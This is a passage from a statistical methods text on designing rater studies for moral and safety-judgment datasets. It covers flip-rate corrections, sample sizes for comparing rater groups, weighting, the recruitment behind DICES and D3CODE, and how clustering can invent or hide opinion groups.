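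Small teams did better because the same budget then covered more suspects, and differences between suspects were the largest part of the variance. Teams of two would not suit a moral dataset, because reliability, like Krippendorff's alpha, describes a whole dataset rather than how raters split on one item. The finding that overlap between teams made little difference also depends on the simulation, which drew every team's raters and suspects from the same two pools. Separate teams would be a serious flaw if one team judged lies and another judged thefts.

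A model can compare raters' severity even when most of the rater-by-item table is empty. If 500 raters each judge 40 items chosen at random from 1,000, each item gets an average of 20 ratings. Two raters share only 1.6 items on average, but the items they share with other raters link them indirectly, and there are enough of these links to compare their severity. Adding five items that everyone judges requires an eighth more ratings and makes the comparison more precise.

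### Answers that change within a week

Raters can also be inconsistent. Suppose 90% of a population considers an act acceptable and 10% does not, but each answer has a 10% chance of being reversed. Then 81% of raters answer "acceptable" and mean it, and another 1% answer "acceptable" by mistake, so the observed split is 82/18. As with careless clicks, adding raters does not correct this. The chance that two randomly chosen raters disagree rises from 0.18 to 0.30. An item that divides people evenly stays at 50/50, so random reversals mainly make settled items look contested.

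If p is the true share and f the chance of a flip, the observed share is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f. Solving for the true share gives

p = (observed share − f)/(1 − 2f)

Researchers can estimate the flip rate f by asking the same people twice. An answer changes if a flip occurs on exactly one of the two occasions, which has probability 2f(1 − f), so 18% of answers change when the flip rate is 10%. A researcher who put 18% into the formula instead of 10% would wrongly correct the 82/18 split to 100/0.

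Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured such changes directly. They asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas, and asked again six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. Answers ran from 1 to 7, with "Neither" in the middle. Between the two occasions, 14% of answers crossed from one side of "Neither" to the other, from 8% for a surgeon who kills a patient for his organs to 20% for diverting poisonous gas. Another 5 to 6% moved onto "Neither" and about as many moved off it. With only three possible answers, roughly one in four would have changed within about a week.

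If the 14% were all random flips, f would be about 7.6%, and a true 90/10 split would appear as 84/16. The average crossing covered half the scale, so the changes weren't small shifts around the middle. More than half of the participants crossed over on at least one dilemma, so the changes didn't come from just a few careless people.

Studies of who should receive a kidney, where participants choose between two patients, have repeated the same questions more often. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions and saw six of the comparisons twice in each. On average, 6 to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual answer to that comparison. If everyone were equally unstable, this would mean that about 11 to 32% of answers change between any two occasions, so the 6 to 20% is not directly comparable with the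 8 to 20% for the sacrificial dilemmas. Only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed enough sessions to be included, and the rest may well have been less consistent.

How consistently a person repeats a moral judgment depends heavily on the item. In the second experiment of *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 82 people judged three one-sided comparisons and three controversial ones over up to ten sessions. They gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the one-sided comparisons and 86 to 88% of the time on the controversial ones. Accidental answers explain little of this inconsistency, since participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases.

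A flip rate of 10% may therefore be too high for a 90/10 item, though the one-sided comparisons divided people 99 to 1 and so don't establish the rate for a 90/10 split. Researchers should not estimate one flip rate for a whole dataset. If they applied the 13% from controversial comparisons to an item with an observed share of 90%, the corrected share would be 104%.

The correction also assumes that when raters change their answers, the change is noise and not a change of mind. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong checked this by bringing 241 of the participants back for a third round. Someone who has found a good reason to change her answer should keep the new one, but people who had changed an answer were more likely to change it again. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas accounted for only about 19% of the changes between categories.

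Leaving more time between ratings seems to add little change. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, analysed 127 people's agreement with general moral statements, such as whether it is wrong that rich children inherit a lot of money. Depending on the topic, 13 to 20% of answers changed sides over two and a half years and 10 to 15% over the following year. If people were steadily revising their views, far more answers should have changed over two and a half years than changed over a week for the dilemmas. They did not, although the questions and participants were different.

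Keswani and colleagues found some real drift. They fitted a simple model of each person's choices in each session and found that the models differed more the further apart the sessions were, which pure noise would not cause. Some people also came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics. The researchers ask whether AI developers should then have a system follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither. They argue that it should take account of considered changes but not those caused by fatigue or inattention.

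A rater who is torn about the mother may lean one way on Monday and the other on Friday without making a mistake on either day. If the dataset is meant to describe how a population would answer on an ordinary day, it should include these changes, and 82/18 is the correct result. The correction is for datasets meant to describe settled views.

One way to correct for flips is to ask every rater three times and keep each rater's most common answer. With a flip rate of 10%, this brings the 82/18 split to 88/12, at triple the cost. It is usually cheaper to ask a few hundred raters twice, estimate the flip rate separately for settled and contested items, and apply the formula. If 18% of answers change across 200 pairs for one kind of item, that rate of change has a standard error of about 3 points. Correcting for a 10% flip rate also raises the standard error of the share by a quarter, even if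 the flip rate is known exactly, so reaching the same precision takes about 56% more raters.

The formula assumes that flips are equally likely in both directions. This is hard to defend when "unsure" is a third answer, because people may switch to it more readily than away from it. There are then eight unknowns, six flip rates and two true shares. If the order of the answers carries no information, two occasions give only five independent numbers, while three give nine. A dataset with three answers therefore needs at least some raters who judge the same items three times, preferably days apart and with names and order changed so that they don't repeat answers from memory.

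## Raters needed when groups in the population matter

A hundred raters can be enough to describe a population fairly well but far too few to describe the groups within it. By Thompson's formula, a hundred independent raters put all three shares within about 11 percentage points of the population's in 95% of samples. If a tenth of the population are single parents, the sample will include only about ten of them, and the margin for their shares is 36 points. If 40% of single parents and 60% of everyone else find it acceptable for the mother to read her son's messages, a random sample of a hundred would show a statistically significant difference only about 23% of the time.

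### Comparing two groups on one item

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for the number of people needed in each group. For a 5% significance level and 80% power it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups that give a particular answer. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the groups don't differ. *Power* is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, and the 0.84 sets it at 80%.

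The formula gives 95 raters per group for shares of 60% and 40%, and 389 for 55% and 45%. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, use a slightly different version that gives 97 and 392. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of raters. The same difference takes fewer raters to detect when both shares are far from one half. *Sample size determination and power analysis using the G*Power software* works through an example with 30% and 10%, also 20 points apart, which takes 62 people per group.

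These numbers assume groups of equal size and a single comparison. In a simple random sample, where one in ten raters is a single parent, detecting the 20-point difference takes about 525 raters instead of 190. Testing all three answers, with the 5% risk of a false alarm divided among them, raises the number of raters needed per group from 95 to 126. Comparing all 28 pairs of eight groups takes 189 raters per group, even for one answer.

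Detecting a difference also takes fewer raters than measuring it precisely. If 95 raters per group show a 20-point difference, the 95% interval runs from 6 to 34 points. Measuring the same difference to within 5 points takes about 740 per group.

### Pooling over items, and when differences cancel

Few projects can afford to pay 190 raters per item, but many questions about groups concern a whole set of items. If single parents are stricter about reading messages, tracking phones and searching bedrooms, a researcher can average the difference over all such cases.

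The saving is limited because each rater's answers resemble one another. Naqvi and colleagues correct for this clustering with the factor 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of items each rater judges and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that comes from differences between raters. The number of raters needed is the number of independent ratings needed, multiplied by this factor and divided by m. The next table assumes an ICC of 0.2, as in the earlier example of rater effects.

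| Items judged by each rater | Raters per group for an average difference of 20 points | Raters per group for 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 389 |
| 5 | 34 | 140 |
| 20 | 23 | 94 |
| 100 | 20 | 81 |

Adding more items cannot reduce these requirements below 19 and 78. If 23 raters per group each judge 20 items from a set of 200, each item gets only about two raters per group. That can be enough to show that single parents are stricter on average, but not which items they are stricter about.

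Averaging across topics can also hide a difference between groups. If single parents are 20 points stricter than others about privacy and 20 points more lenient about drugs, and the dataset has the same number of items on each topic, the average difference is zero. A researcher who expects this can choose the topics before looking at the data and average within each topic.

If a researcher doesn't know which group will score higher on each item, she can square the differences so that positive and negative ones don't cancel. Sampling error inflates the squares, so she must subtract its variance. With five raters per group and a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction, the squared differences average 0.136, of which 0.096 is sampling variance and 0.04 is real. About a hundred items, each judged by different people, would give roughly 80% power to show that the groups differ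 on at least some items.

### Weights, quotas and models

When a group is underrepresented among the raters, researchers usually give its members more weight. Suppose a group makes up 30% of the population but only 10 of 100 raters. Each of the ten gets a weight of 30/10 = 3, and each of the others gets 70/90, or about 0.78. The group then counts for 30% of the estimate, as it should, but that 30% is based on only ten people's judgments.

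Kish's formula measures the cost:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

According to the blog Healthcare Economist, the result is approximately the size of an equally weighted sample with the same precision. Here it is 100²/144.4, or about 69. Accepting that loss of precision makes sense if the groups differ enough. For example, if 40% of the group approves and 60% of everyone else does, approval is 54% in the population but averages 58% in the unweighted sample. Weighting removes that bias. It raises the standard error from 4.9 to 5.9 points, but the typical total error still falls slightly, from 6.3 to 5.9. If the groups agreed, weighting would only add noise.

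Kish's formula uses only the weights. The blog post *two design effects* points out that the formula treats weighting as increasing variance, although weighting by traits that predict the answers can reduce it. If everyone in the group approved and nobody else did, the weighted approval share would be exactly 30% in every sample that included people from both inside and outside the group, but the formula would still give an effective size of 69.

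Recruiting by quota avoids the problem by fixing the number of raters from each group in advance. The next table shows what a designer can do with 100 raters.

| Raters from the group that is 30% of the population | Effective sample size for the population | Standard error of a 50% share within the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 35 points |
| 10 | 69 | 16 points |
| 30 | 100 | 9 points |
| 50 | 86 | 7 points |

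A quota of 30 suits an estimate for the whole population, and 50 suits a comparison between groups. The Survey Statistician (2020) notes that oversampling gives members of the small group a higher chance of selection, so with a quota of 50 the overall estimate again needs weights. A quota controls how many single parents take part but not which ones.

A third option, *multilevel regression and poststratification*, is useful when there are too many combinations of traits to recruit enough raters for each. The researcher fits a multilevel model with effects for traits such as age and ethnicity, uses it to predict how people with each combination would answer, and averages the predictions, weighting each by the number of people with that combination in the census. A census has these counts for adults in Brazil, but for a chatbot's users the researcher would need the company's figures on who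 they are.

The model shrinks the estimates for small groups toward the average, much as the Dirichlet-multinomial model does for items. Suppose overall approval is 60%, groups typically differ from that by about 10 points, and four of a group's ten raters approve. The model would estimate roughly 54% approval for that group rather than 40%. This shrinkage can improve an estimate for the whole population, but the 54% would be poor evidence that the group agrees with everyone else.

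### How DICES and D3CODE recruited their raters

The DICES conversations, used earlier to illustrate shrinkage, come in two sets with different designs. For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues planned for 120 American raters, ten in each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups. They recruited 123, who each rated all 350 conversations, and then excluded 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This removed 6 of 29 Black raters but none of 22 Latino raters, so a study designer should recruit spare people in every group.

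The remaining 104 raters included 57 women and 47 men, and 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 25 white and 13 multiracial people. On a single conversation, comparing women with men has 80% power only if the groups differ by about 27 percentage points or more. For Black and white raters, the difference must be nearly 40 points. Smaller groups have too few raters to compare on single conversations. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) counts 48 combinations of traits among the 123 raters, an average of fewer than three people for each. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) instead applied multilevel models to all the DICES ratings together.

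For DICES-990, Aroyo and colleagues recruited 93 people in India and 80 in the United States, each of whom rated only some of the 990 conversations. They report 60 to 70 ratings per conversation, while *SimBench* gives an average of 72. Each conversation therefore has somewhat more than 30 raters per country, enough to detect differences between the countries of a little over 30 points. Aroyo and colleagues controlled how many raters came from each country but not from each ethnic group, and only 11 of the 173 raters were Black.

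*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covers much more of the world, with 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions judging how offensive 4,554 social media comments were. Each region supplied more than 500 people. Men and women could each make up at most 60% of a region's raters, and at least 15% were to be 50 or older. The age quota was hard to meet, and only 10% of raters in Sub-Saharan Africa and 13% in Latin America were in that age group. All raters had to report a high level of English, so the Brazilian sample, for example, represents Brazilians who read English well.

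In the study by Davani and colleagues, each person judged 40 comments, and at least three people in each of the eight regions rated each comment, for a total of at least 24. Five hundred people are plenty for estimating a region's average, but three are too few to show how people in a region judge a single comment. Davani and colleagues still list the comments on which the regions disagreed most. One, about transgender athletes, was rated offensive in four regions and not offensive in the other four. If 60% of people in every region found a comment offensive, the majority votes of three raters per region would still split four to four about 19% of the time, or 27% of the time if people in every region were evenly divided.

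The same problem affects their finding that regions disagree most about comments that mention social groups. They measure disagreement by the standard deviation of the regional majority votes, which averaged 0.47 for these comments. If the eight votes were coin tosses, the average would be about 0.46, so these comments may divide people within every region without the regions differing from each other.

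The results pooled over all comments are more convincing. In six of the eight regions, raters agreed significantly more with people from their own region than with people from elsewhere. The difference remained significant in three regions after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest ratio of within-region to cross-region agreement was 1.36, for Sub-Saharan Africa.

A balanced pool of raters doesn't guarantee that every item gets a balanced set of raters. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports a study that balanced both. It drew raters evenly from groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity, and roughly equal numbers from each group rated each of about 1,000 prompt-image pairs.

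### Attributing polarization to groups

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Polarization to Annotator Groups*, pool items to ask whether known groups account for two-peaked opinion. Their metric, *apunim*, builds on nDFU, the measure of a second peak. For each item, they calculate nDFU among one group's answers and among random sets of raters of the same size. They average both over the items and calculate

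apunim = (group average − random average) / (1 − random average)

If men agree with each other and women agree with each other, but the two groups disagree, each group has a lower nDFU than a random mix of raters, so apunim is negative. The article and apunim's *Module Documentation* interpret the sign the opposite way. But in apunim's *Usage Examples*, two groups that agree internally and disagree with each other score −1.35 and −1.78. These scores are negative, as the formula implies, and fall outside the article's stated range of −1 to 1. The article concludes from a positive value that very religious raters agree with each other but not with everyone else. By the formula, a positive value means they are more divided among themselves than a random mix of raters.

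Calculating nDFU separately for each item matters. If two groups agree internally but disagree about which of two comments is toxic, merging the answers to both comments makes each group look divided and hides the difference between the groups. Even with separate calculations, a group that is united on some items and split on others can score near zero when the item scores are averaged.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos applied apunim to four datasets.

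| Dataset | Task | Items | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Toxicity | 106,035 comments | 5 |
| Sap | Hate speech | 626 comments | 5–6 |
| DICES-350 | Chatbot safety | 350 conversations | 123 |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot safety | 990 conversations | about 73 |

Their table swaps the two DICES sets and reports the number of ratings as the number of comments. It lists 43,050 comments with 123 raters each under DICES-990, but Aroyo and colleagues' figures show that these numbers belong to DICES-350, which has 350 × 123 = 43,050 ratings.

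Ethnicity was the trait most consistently linked to polarization, especially in the hate speech data, which here include the DICES raters' answers about bias. In DICES-990, part of that link may reflect the raters' country, since more than half of them lived in India.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also report that most items had some polarization that no division of the raters could explain. They suggest the task, the instructions or chance as causes. Where only five people rated each item, chance alone could produce much of it. To exclude items without polarization, they analysed only those with an nDFU above 0.2. But if a population divides 80/10/10 between "acceptable", "unsure" and "unacceptable", which is a single peak, about 28% of samples of five exceed that threshold by chance, and demographic traits can't explain the second peak in those samples.

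### Are twenty raters per item enough?

To find the minimum number of raters, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos repeatedly drew random subsets of each item's raters, starting with three. They measured how much the average nDFU within groups varied over 30 draws. The variation shrank as the subsets grew, but after about 20 raters per item, adding more reduced it only marginally.

This guidance is useful for averages over a dataset like theirs, but it doesn't apply much beyond that. The evidence for 20 raters comes from the DICES sets, the only ones with more than six raters per item. Most DICES items were hardly polarized on the question about bias, probably because developers had already trained the chatbot to avoid racist speech, as Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest. When nearly all raters agree, nDFU stays close to zero in most samples and its average settles quickly, but it would vary more on contested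 moral dilemmas.

A stable average can also be wrong, because averaging over more items doesn't remove the bias of nDFU in small samples. The test measured only how much the average varied from draw to draw.

A sample of twenty raters per item also leaves few raters in each group. If they are split evenly between two groups, each has ten, and a comparison on one item has 80% power only if the groups differ by more than 50 points. An even split among the five ethnic groups in DICES-350 leaves four raters in each.

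## Sorting items or raters into groups: false splits and false merges

Researchers can group raters by age, ethnicity or country before anyone judges an item, but they also look for groups in the answers. Some sort items by the share of raters who gave each answer. They might separate items into settled (nearly everyone agrees), contested (raters divide between "acceptable" and "unacceptable") and uncertain (many answer "unsure"). Others sort raters by their answers across items, looking for camps such as people who put a teenager's privacy above a parent's worry.

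Chance produces two opposite errors when researchers sort items or raters into groups. A *false split* puts items or raters of one true kind into two groups, and a *false merge* puts two true kinds into one group. When researchers sort items, the noise depends on the number of raters per item, and adding items does little to reduce it. When they sort raters, they need enough raters and enough items judged by each rater.

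### Two kinds of item with ten raters each

Suppose a dataset contains two kinds of item. On "divided" items, 50% of the population answers "acceptable", 20% "unsure" and 30% "unacceptable". On "approved" items, the shares are 70%, 10% and 20%, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.20.

Two divided items have identical true shares, but the shares in samples of ten raters will rarely match. Both samples contain sampling error, so the expected distance between them is √2 times the expected distance between one sample and the population. With ten raters, the expected distance between the two samples is 0.24. This is the *noise floor*, the average distance between two samples from the same population, and here it is larger than the real difference between the two kinds of item.

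The next table compares pairs of items of the same kind with pairs of items of different kinds. Its last column assumes the researcher knows the true shares for both kinds and assigns each item to the kind that makes its answers more probable.

| Raters per item | Average measured distance, two divided items | Average measured distance, one divided and one approved item | Chance that a same-kind pair is split, or a mixed pair merged |
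|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 38% |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 28% |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 3% |

Tossing a coin for each item would give 50% in the last column, so ten raters are not much better than guessing. About a quarter of the items end up in the wrong group, which causes false splits and false merges at the same rate. A hundred raters lower the noise floor to 0.08, well below the real difference. In practice the researcher must also estimate the shares of each kind. More items help with that, but they don't bring any single item's measured shares closer to the true ones.

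The effect of a false merge depends on what the groups are for. *Neighborhood-based Pooling for Population-level Label Distribution Learning* (2020) groups items with similar answers and gives each item the pooled shares of its group, because most datasets have too few ratings per item. *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data* (2023) trains models on shares pooled in this way. If a group contains equal numbers of divided and approved items, every item in it gets shares of 60/15/25, which are 0.10 from the truth. An item's own ten answers are off by about 0.16 on average, so the false merge improves the estimates. With a hundred raters per item, it would make them worse. If the goal is to count the kinds of dilemma, a false merge would be a serious error at any K.

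### Why some methods always find groups

*K-means* is the most common clustering method. The researcher chooses a number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the data, often at random. It assigns each item or rater to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

To choose k, researchers often try several values and keep the one with the highest *silhouette score*. For each case, the score compares a, the average distance to the other members of its group, with b, the average distance to the members of the nearest other group:

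silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A case whose average distance is 0.1 from the other cases in its own group and 0.3 from those in the nearest other group has a silhouette score of 0.67. The average score over all cases can range from −1 to 1, and many researchers take 0.5 or more as evidence of real groups.

The silhouette is undefined for a single group because b doesn't exist. A search for the best score therefore has to start at k = 2, and it will split even a population with no groups. The 0.5 threshold doesn't reliably prevent this. If raters differ only in how many acts they accept, and their acceptance rates are spread evenly, k-means cuts the range in the middle and the average silhouette is 0.63. If the rates instead follow a single bell-shaped distribution, the same cut scores about 0.55.

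*Latent class analysis* can return a single group. It assumes that each rater belongs to a hidden class, that each class has its own probability of giving each answer to each item, and that answers to different items are independent within a class. The algorithm finds the class sizes and probabilities that make the observed answers most likely, then calculates each rater's probability of belonging to each class. A researcher can fit models with one, two or more classes and compare them using a criterion that penalises extra classes.

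False splits can still happen because the independence assumption is strong. If raters range smoothly from lenient to strict, someone who condemns one act is more likely to condemn the next. Reproducing that pattern takes more than one class, such as separate lenient, moderate and strict classes, so the comparison favours several classes even though the raters differ only by degree. Researchers can therefore mistake the rater effects discussed earlier for moral camps.

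### How far apart groups must be

Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, simulated data with known groups to see when common methods would detect them. They measured the *separation* of two groups as the distance between their centres, in within-group standard deviations. For two equal bell-shaped groups, a cut halfway between the centres misplaces about 2% of cases at a separation of 4, 7% at 3, and 16% at 2.

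For their estimates of power, the simulated datasets had between 10 and 160 cases, two measurements per case and two to four groups, with separations from 1 to 10. They generated 100 datasets for each combination and counted the groups as detected if the silhouette reached 0.5. These are the detection rates for two groups of equal size:

| Cases in total | K-means, separation 3 | K-means, separation 4 | Fuzzy c-means, separation 3 |
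|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 82% | 77% |
| 20 | 55% | 92% | 82% |
| 40 | 38% | 97% | 93% |
| 80 | 22% | 98% | 91% |
| 160 | 22% | 100% | 98% |

At a separation of 4, k-means works well with 20 to 30 cases per group, the number Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend. At a separation of 3, adding cases makes k-means less likely to detect the groups, probably because of the fixed silhouette threshold of 0.5. The typical silhouette at that separation is just under 0.5, so small samples sometimes exceed the threshold by chance, while large ones settle below it. The failure to detect the groups is therefore partly due to the threshold.

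*Fuzzy c-means* gives each case a degree of membership in every group instead of assigning it to one. This suits overlapping groups, where a case halfway between two centres could belong to either. Mixture models, which include latent class analysis, similarly give each case a probability of belonging to each group. When Dalmaijer and colleagues compared the methods on datasets of 120 cases, both approaches always detected groups at a separation of 3, while k-means needed 4. Both were scored with a version of the silhouette that tends to be higher, so the researchers also checked for false alarms. When the data had only one group, none of the three methods reached a silhouette of 0.5 in any of 100 datasets.

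That is reassuring for data like theirs, with two unrelated measurements, but the 0.55 for a single scale of strictness shows it doesn't hold in general. It doesn't cover small samples either. At a separation of 1, where the groups largely overlap, k-means still "detected" them in 22% of datasets with ten cases. A single group of ten would probably be reported as two about as often.

Smaller groups are harder to find. When one group made up only 10% of the cases, k-means needed a separation of about 5 to find it. A sample also needs 200 to 300 cases in total to include 20 to 30 members of such a group.

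### What separation means for items and for raters

For items, the "cases" in these simulations are the items themselves. If all items of one kind have the same true shares, the spread within a kind comes entirely from sampling error, so more raters per item increase the separation. It is roughly

√(K × sum of (difference in share)² / (average share))

where the sum runs over the three answers. For divided and approved items, the separation is about 1.3 with ten raters and 4.2 with a hundred. It takes about 52 raters per item to reach 3 and about 92 to reach 4. Adding items without adding raters per item leaves the separation at 1.3.

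Coarser categories need far fewer raters. By the same formula, about 17 raters give a separation of 4 between settled items that divide 90/5/5 and contested items that divide 45/10/45. All these numbers are optimistic, because real items of the same kind also differ in their true shares, and adding raters doesn't reduce that variation.

For raters, every item they judge adds to the separation. If δ is the difference between two camps on one item, in standard deviations, Dalmaijer and colleagues combine the items as

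separation = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … )

Suppose 60% of one camp and 40% of the other give a certain answer to each item. Then δ is about 0.41 for each item, and a separation of 4 takes 96 items per rater. If the percentages are 80% and 20% instead, seven or eight items are enough. Items on which the camps agree add noise without increasing the separation.

Having many items also lowers the silhouette, because small random differences add up. In simulations with 15 measurements per case, no dataset had a silhouette above 0.5 in its original form, even when the groups differed strongly. Some exceeded 0.5 after *multidimensional scaling*, which places the cases on a plane while preserving the distances between them as well as possible.

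### Groups of raters in recent studies

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, grouped 348 people who had labelled English tweets as sexist or not. They grouped people by how often they said yes, how often they agreed with the majority, and how evenly their answers were divided. They tried every number of groups from 2 to 20, and three groups gave the highest silhouette score, 0.43. On average, members of the three groups called 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets sexist.

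When 390 people who labelled Spanish tweets were sorted into groups, a two-group split scored higher than a three-group split (0.465 against 0.349). The researchers still chose three, because one of the two groups contained people who had said yes to anywhere from 7% to 89% of tweets. That was reasonable for their purpose of training one AI model for each labelling style. But they didn't test whether the raters formed groups, and the results are compatible with a single scale from lenient to strict, cut into three parts. Each team of six also labelled a separate set of about 57 tweets, so some people may have said yes more often because their tweets were worse.

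*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) grouped raters by how well each pair agreed on the items both had judged. It set the number of groups equal to the smallest number of raters on any item, usually an odd number to avoid ties. A Nigerian Pidgin dataset had at least three raters per text, so its eleven raters were divided into groups of three, three and five. The groups helped models predict labels, but the minimum number of raters per item determined how many groups there were. Scoring agreement between pairs also requires raters to have many items in common. In the earlier example of 500 raters who each judge 40 of 1,000 items, two raters share fewer than two items on average.

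A questionnaire about moral values avoids the overlap problem because everyone answers the same questions. In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) used one to divide 57 raters of YouTube comments into groups of 41 and 16. They chose the number of groups with the silhouette and two similar scores, none of which can be calculated for a single group. As validation, they report that group membership correlated with the raters' scores on authority (0.76) and purity (0.79). This is weak evidence that the groups are distinct, because the same scores were used to form them. Cutting a single bell-shaped distribution of scores into groups of 72% and 28%, the proportions here, would also give a correlation of about 0.75 between score and group.

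The D3CODE study of offensive comments had far more raters, 4,309 in all. Davani and colleagues applied k-means to the raters' scores on six moral values, such as care, loyalty and purity. They chose six groups by the *elbow method*, in which researchers plot the total distance of raters from their group centres against the number of groups, then look for the point where adding another group reduces that distance only slightly. The distance falls with every added group, even in data without real groups, so the method depends on judging where the curve bends.

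One of the six groups agreed more than any other with every moral statement, and its members came mainly from the Indian cultural sphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. Another group agreed least with most of the statements, and its members came mainly from Western Europe, Oceania and East Asia. These two groups may differ partly in how readily their members agree with any statement.

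Davani and colleagues then checked whether the groups also judged comments differently. In one group, the ratio of agreement within the group to agreement with outsiders was 1.46, higher than in any region. In four others it was between 0.97 and 1.05, so their members agreed about as much with outsiders as with each other. In the sixth it was 0.75. People with similar moral values therefore didn't reliably judge offensiveness alike, and region was generally a better predictor of agreement. They report no test of whether the same six groups would appear in another sample.

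### The number of opinion groups in Polis

Polis is a consultation platform where participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, many written by other participants. Governments in Taiwan, Austria and elsewhere have used it, and their reports often lead with the number of opinion groups. The software reduces the votes to two dimensions by *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which participants differ most, then groups participants with k-means. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) points out that principal component analysis was not designed for such votes and that k-means can leave some people far from the centre of their own group.

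Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Polis sorts participants into two to five groups. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, within the same limits, and could compare it with the reported number in 112 conversations.

| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recalculated (112 conversations) |
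|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

The two numbers matched in 70 of the 112 conversations. The recalculation found more groups in 33 and fewer in 9.

These mismatches arise mainly because Polis updates its groups while votes are still arriving. Each update starts from the previous one's axes, centres and number of groups, and a smoothing rule slows changes in that number. The reported groups therefore depend on the order in which votes arrived, whereas Gelauff grouped the final votes in one step. Sampling noise can't explain the mismatches, because both numbers come from the same people's votes. The random starting point had little influence, since repeated runs gave identical groupings in 97.8% of cases. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recalculated numbers are more correct.

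Sampling noise is a separate problem, which the study didn't measure. Measuring it would require redrawing the participants and repeating the grouping. The noise could be large, because Polis includes people in the groups after as few as seven votes. Suppose one camp agrees with each statement 70% of the time and the other 30%. Even if the researcher knew these rates, sorting people by seven votes would put about one in eight in the wrong camp. With 28 votes, the median for a first session, the error would fall to about one in a hundred.

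The software found exactly two groups in three quarters of the conversations, but it cannot report fewer than two and would usually report two even for a public with no camps. At the other extreme, *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation that reported five opinion groups, the maximum, among 104 online voters. That is about 21 people per group on average, so unless the groups were almost equal in size, some fell below the recommended 20.

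### Comparing the data with a population that has no groups

The most direct check for a false split is to simulate data from a single group and see whether the same method still finds groups. *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering* (Hennig and Lin, 2015) gives a general procedure. For moral items, a researcher could fit the Dirichlet-multinomial model, in which items vary smoothly around one average. She could then generate datasets from it, for example 500, with the same N and K as the real one, and apply the same clustering method to each. If 30 of the 500 have a silhouette score at least as high as the real data's, the p-value is (30 + 1)/(500 + 1), or about 6%.

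The simulated population should have every feature of the real one except groups. A model in which all items have identical shares would be too easy to reject, and rejecting it would show only that items differ. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) calls such a model a "straw man". The researcher should also check the fitted Dirichlet distribution. If its parameters are below 1, it concentrates items near the edges, where one answer is almost absent, and the researcher must decide whether such a population still counts as a single group. A simulation of raters should keep their differences in strictness and in the use of "unsure", as well as the record of who judged which items.

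The simulations can also help choose the number of groups. For each number of groups, the researcher subtracts the average silhouette of the simulated datasets from the silhouette of the real data, then divides by the standard deviation of the simulated silhouettes. Hennig and Lin did this with data on the finances of 17,430 Americans. The ordinary silhouette was highest for two groups, but data simulated without groups scored about as high when split in two. Compared with the simulations, eight groups scored highest and three scored almost as high.

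A significant result doesn't show which items belong together. With ten raters per item, a non-significant result is weak evidence against groups, because the noise from so few raters can hide real ones.

### Testing whether the groups come back

A researcher can test whether item groups are stable by randomly dividing each item's raters into two halves, clustering the items separately with each half, and comparing the two groupings. The *adjusted Rand index* measures how well two groupings match. It counts the pairs of items that both groupings put together or both keep apart, then corrects for chance so that identical groupings score 1 and random ones average 0.

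For equal numbers of divided and approved items, the index would be about 0.06 with twenty raters per item (ten in each half), 0.57 with a hundred, and 0.87 with two hundred. These figures again assume that the researcher knows the true shares of both kinds. They understate the reliability of the full dataset, which has twice as many raters as each half. Even so, 0.06 is a clear sign that the groups are mostly noise.

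For groups of raters, the same test divides the items instead. An alternative, the *bootstrap*, keeps the sample at full size by redrawing the raters with replacement many times. It repeats the clustering on each new sample and compares the result with the original.

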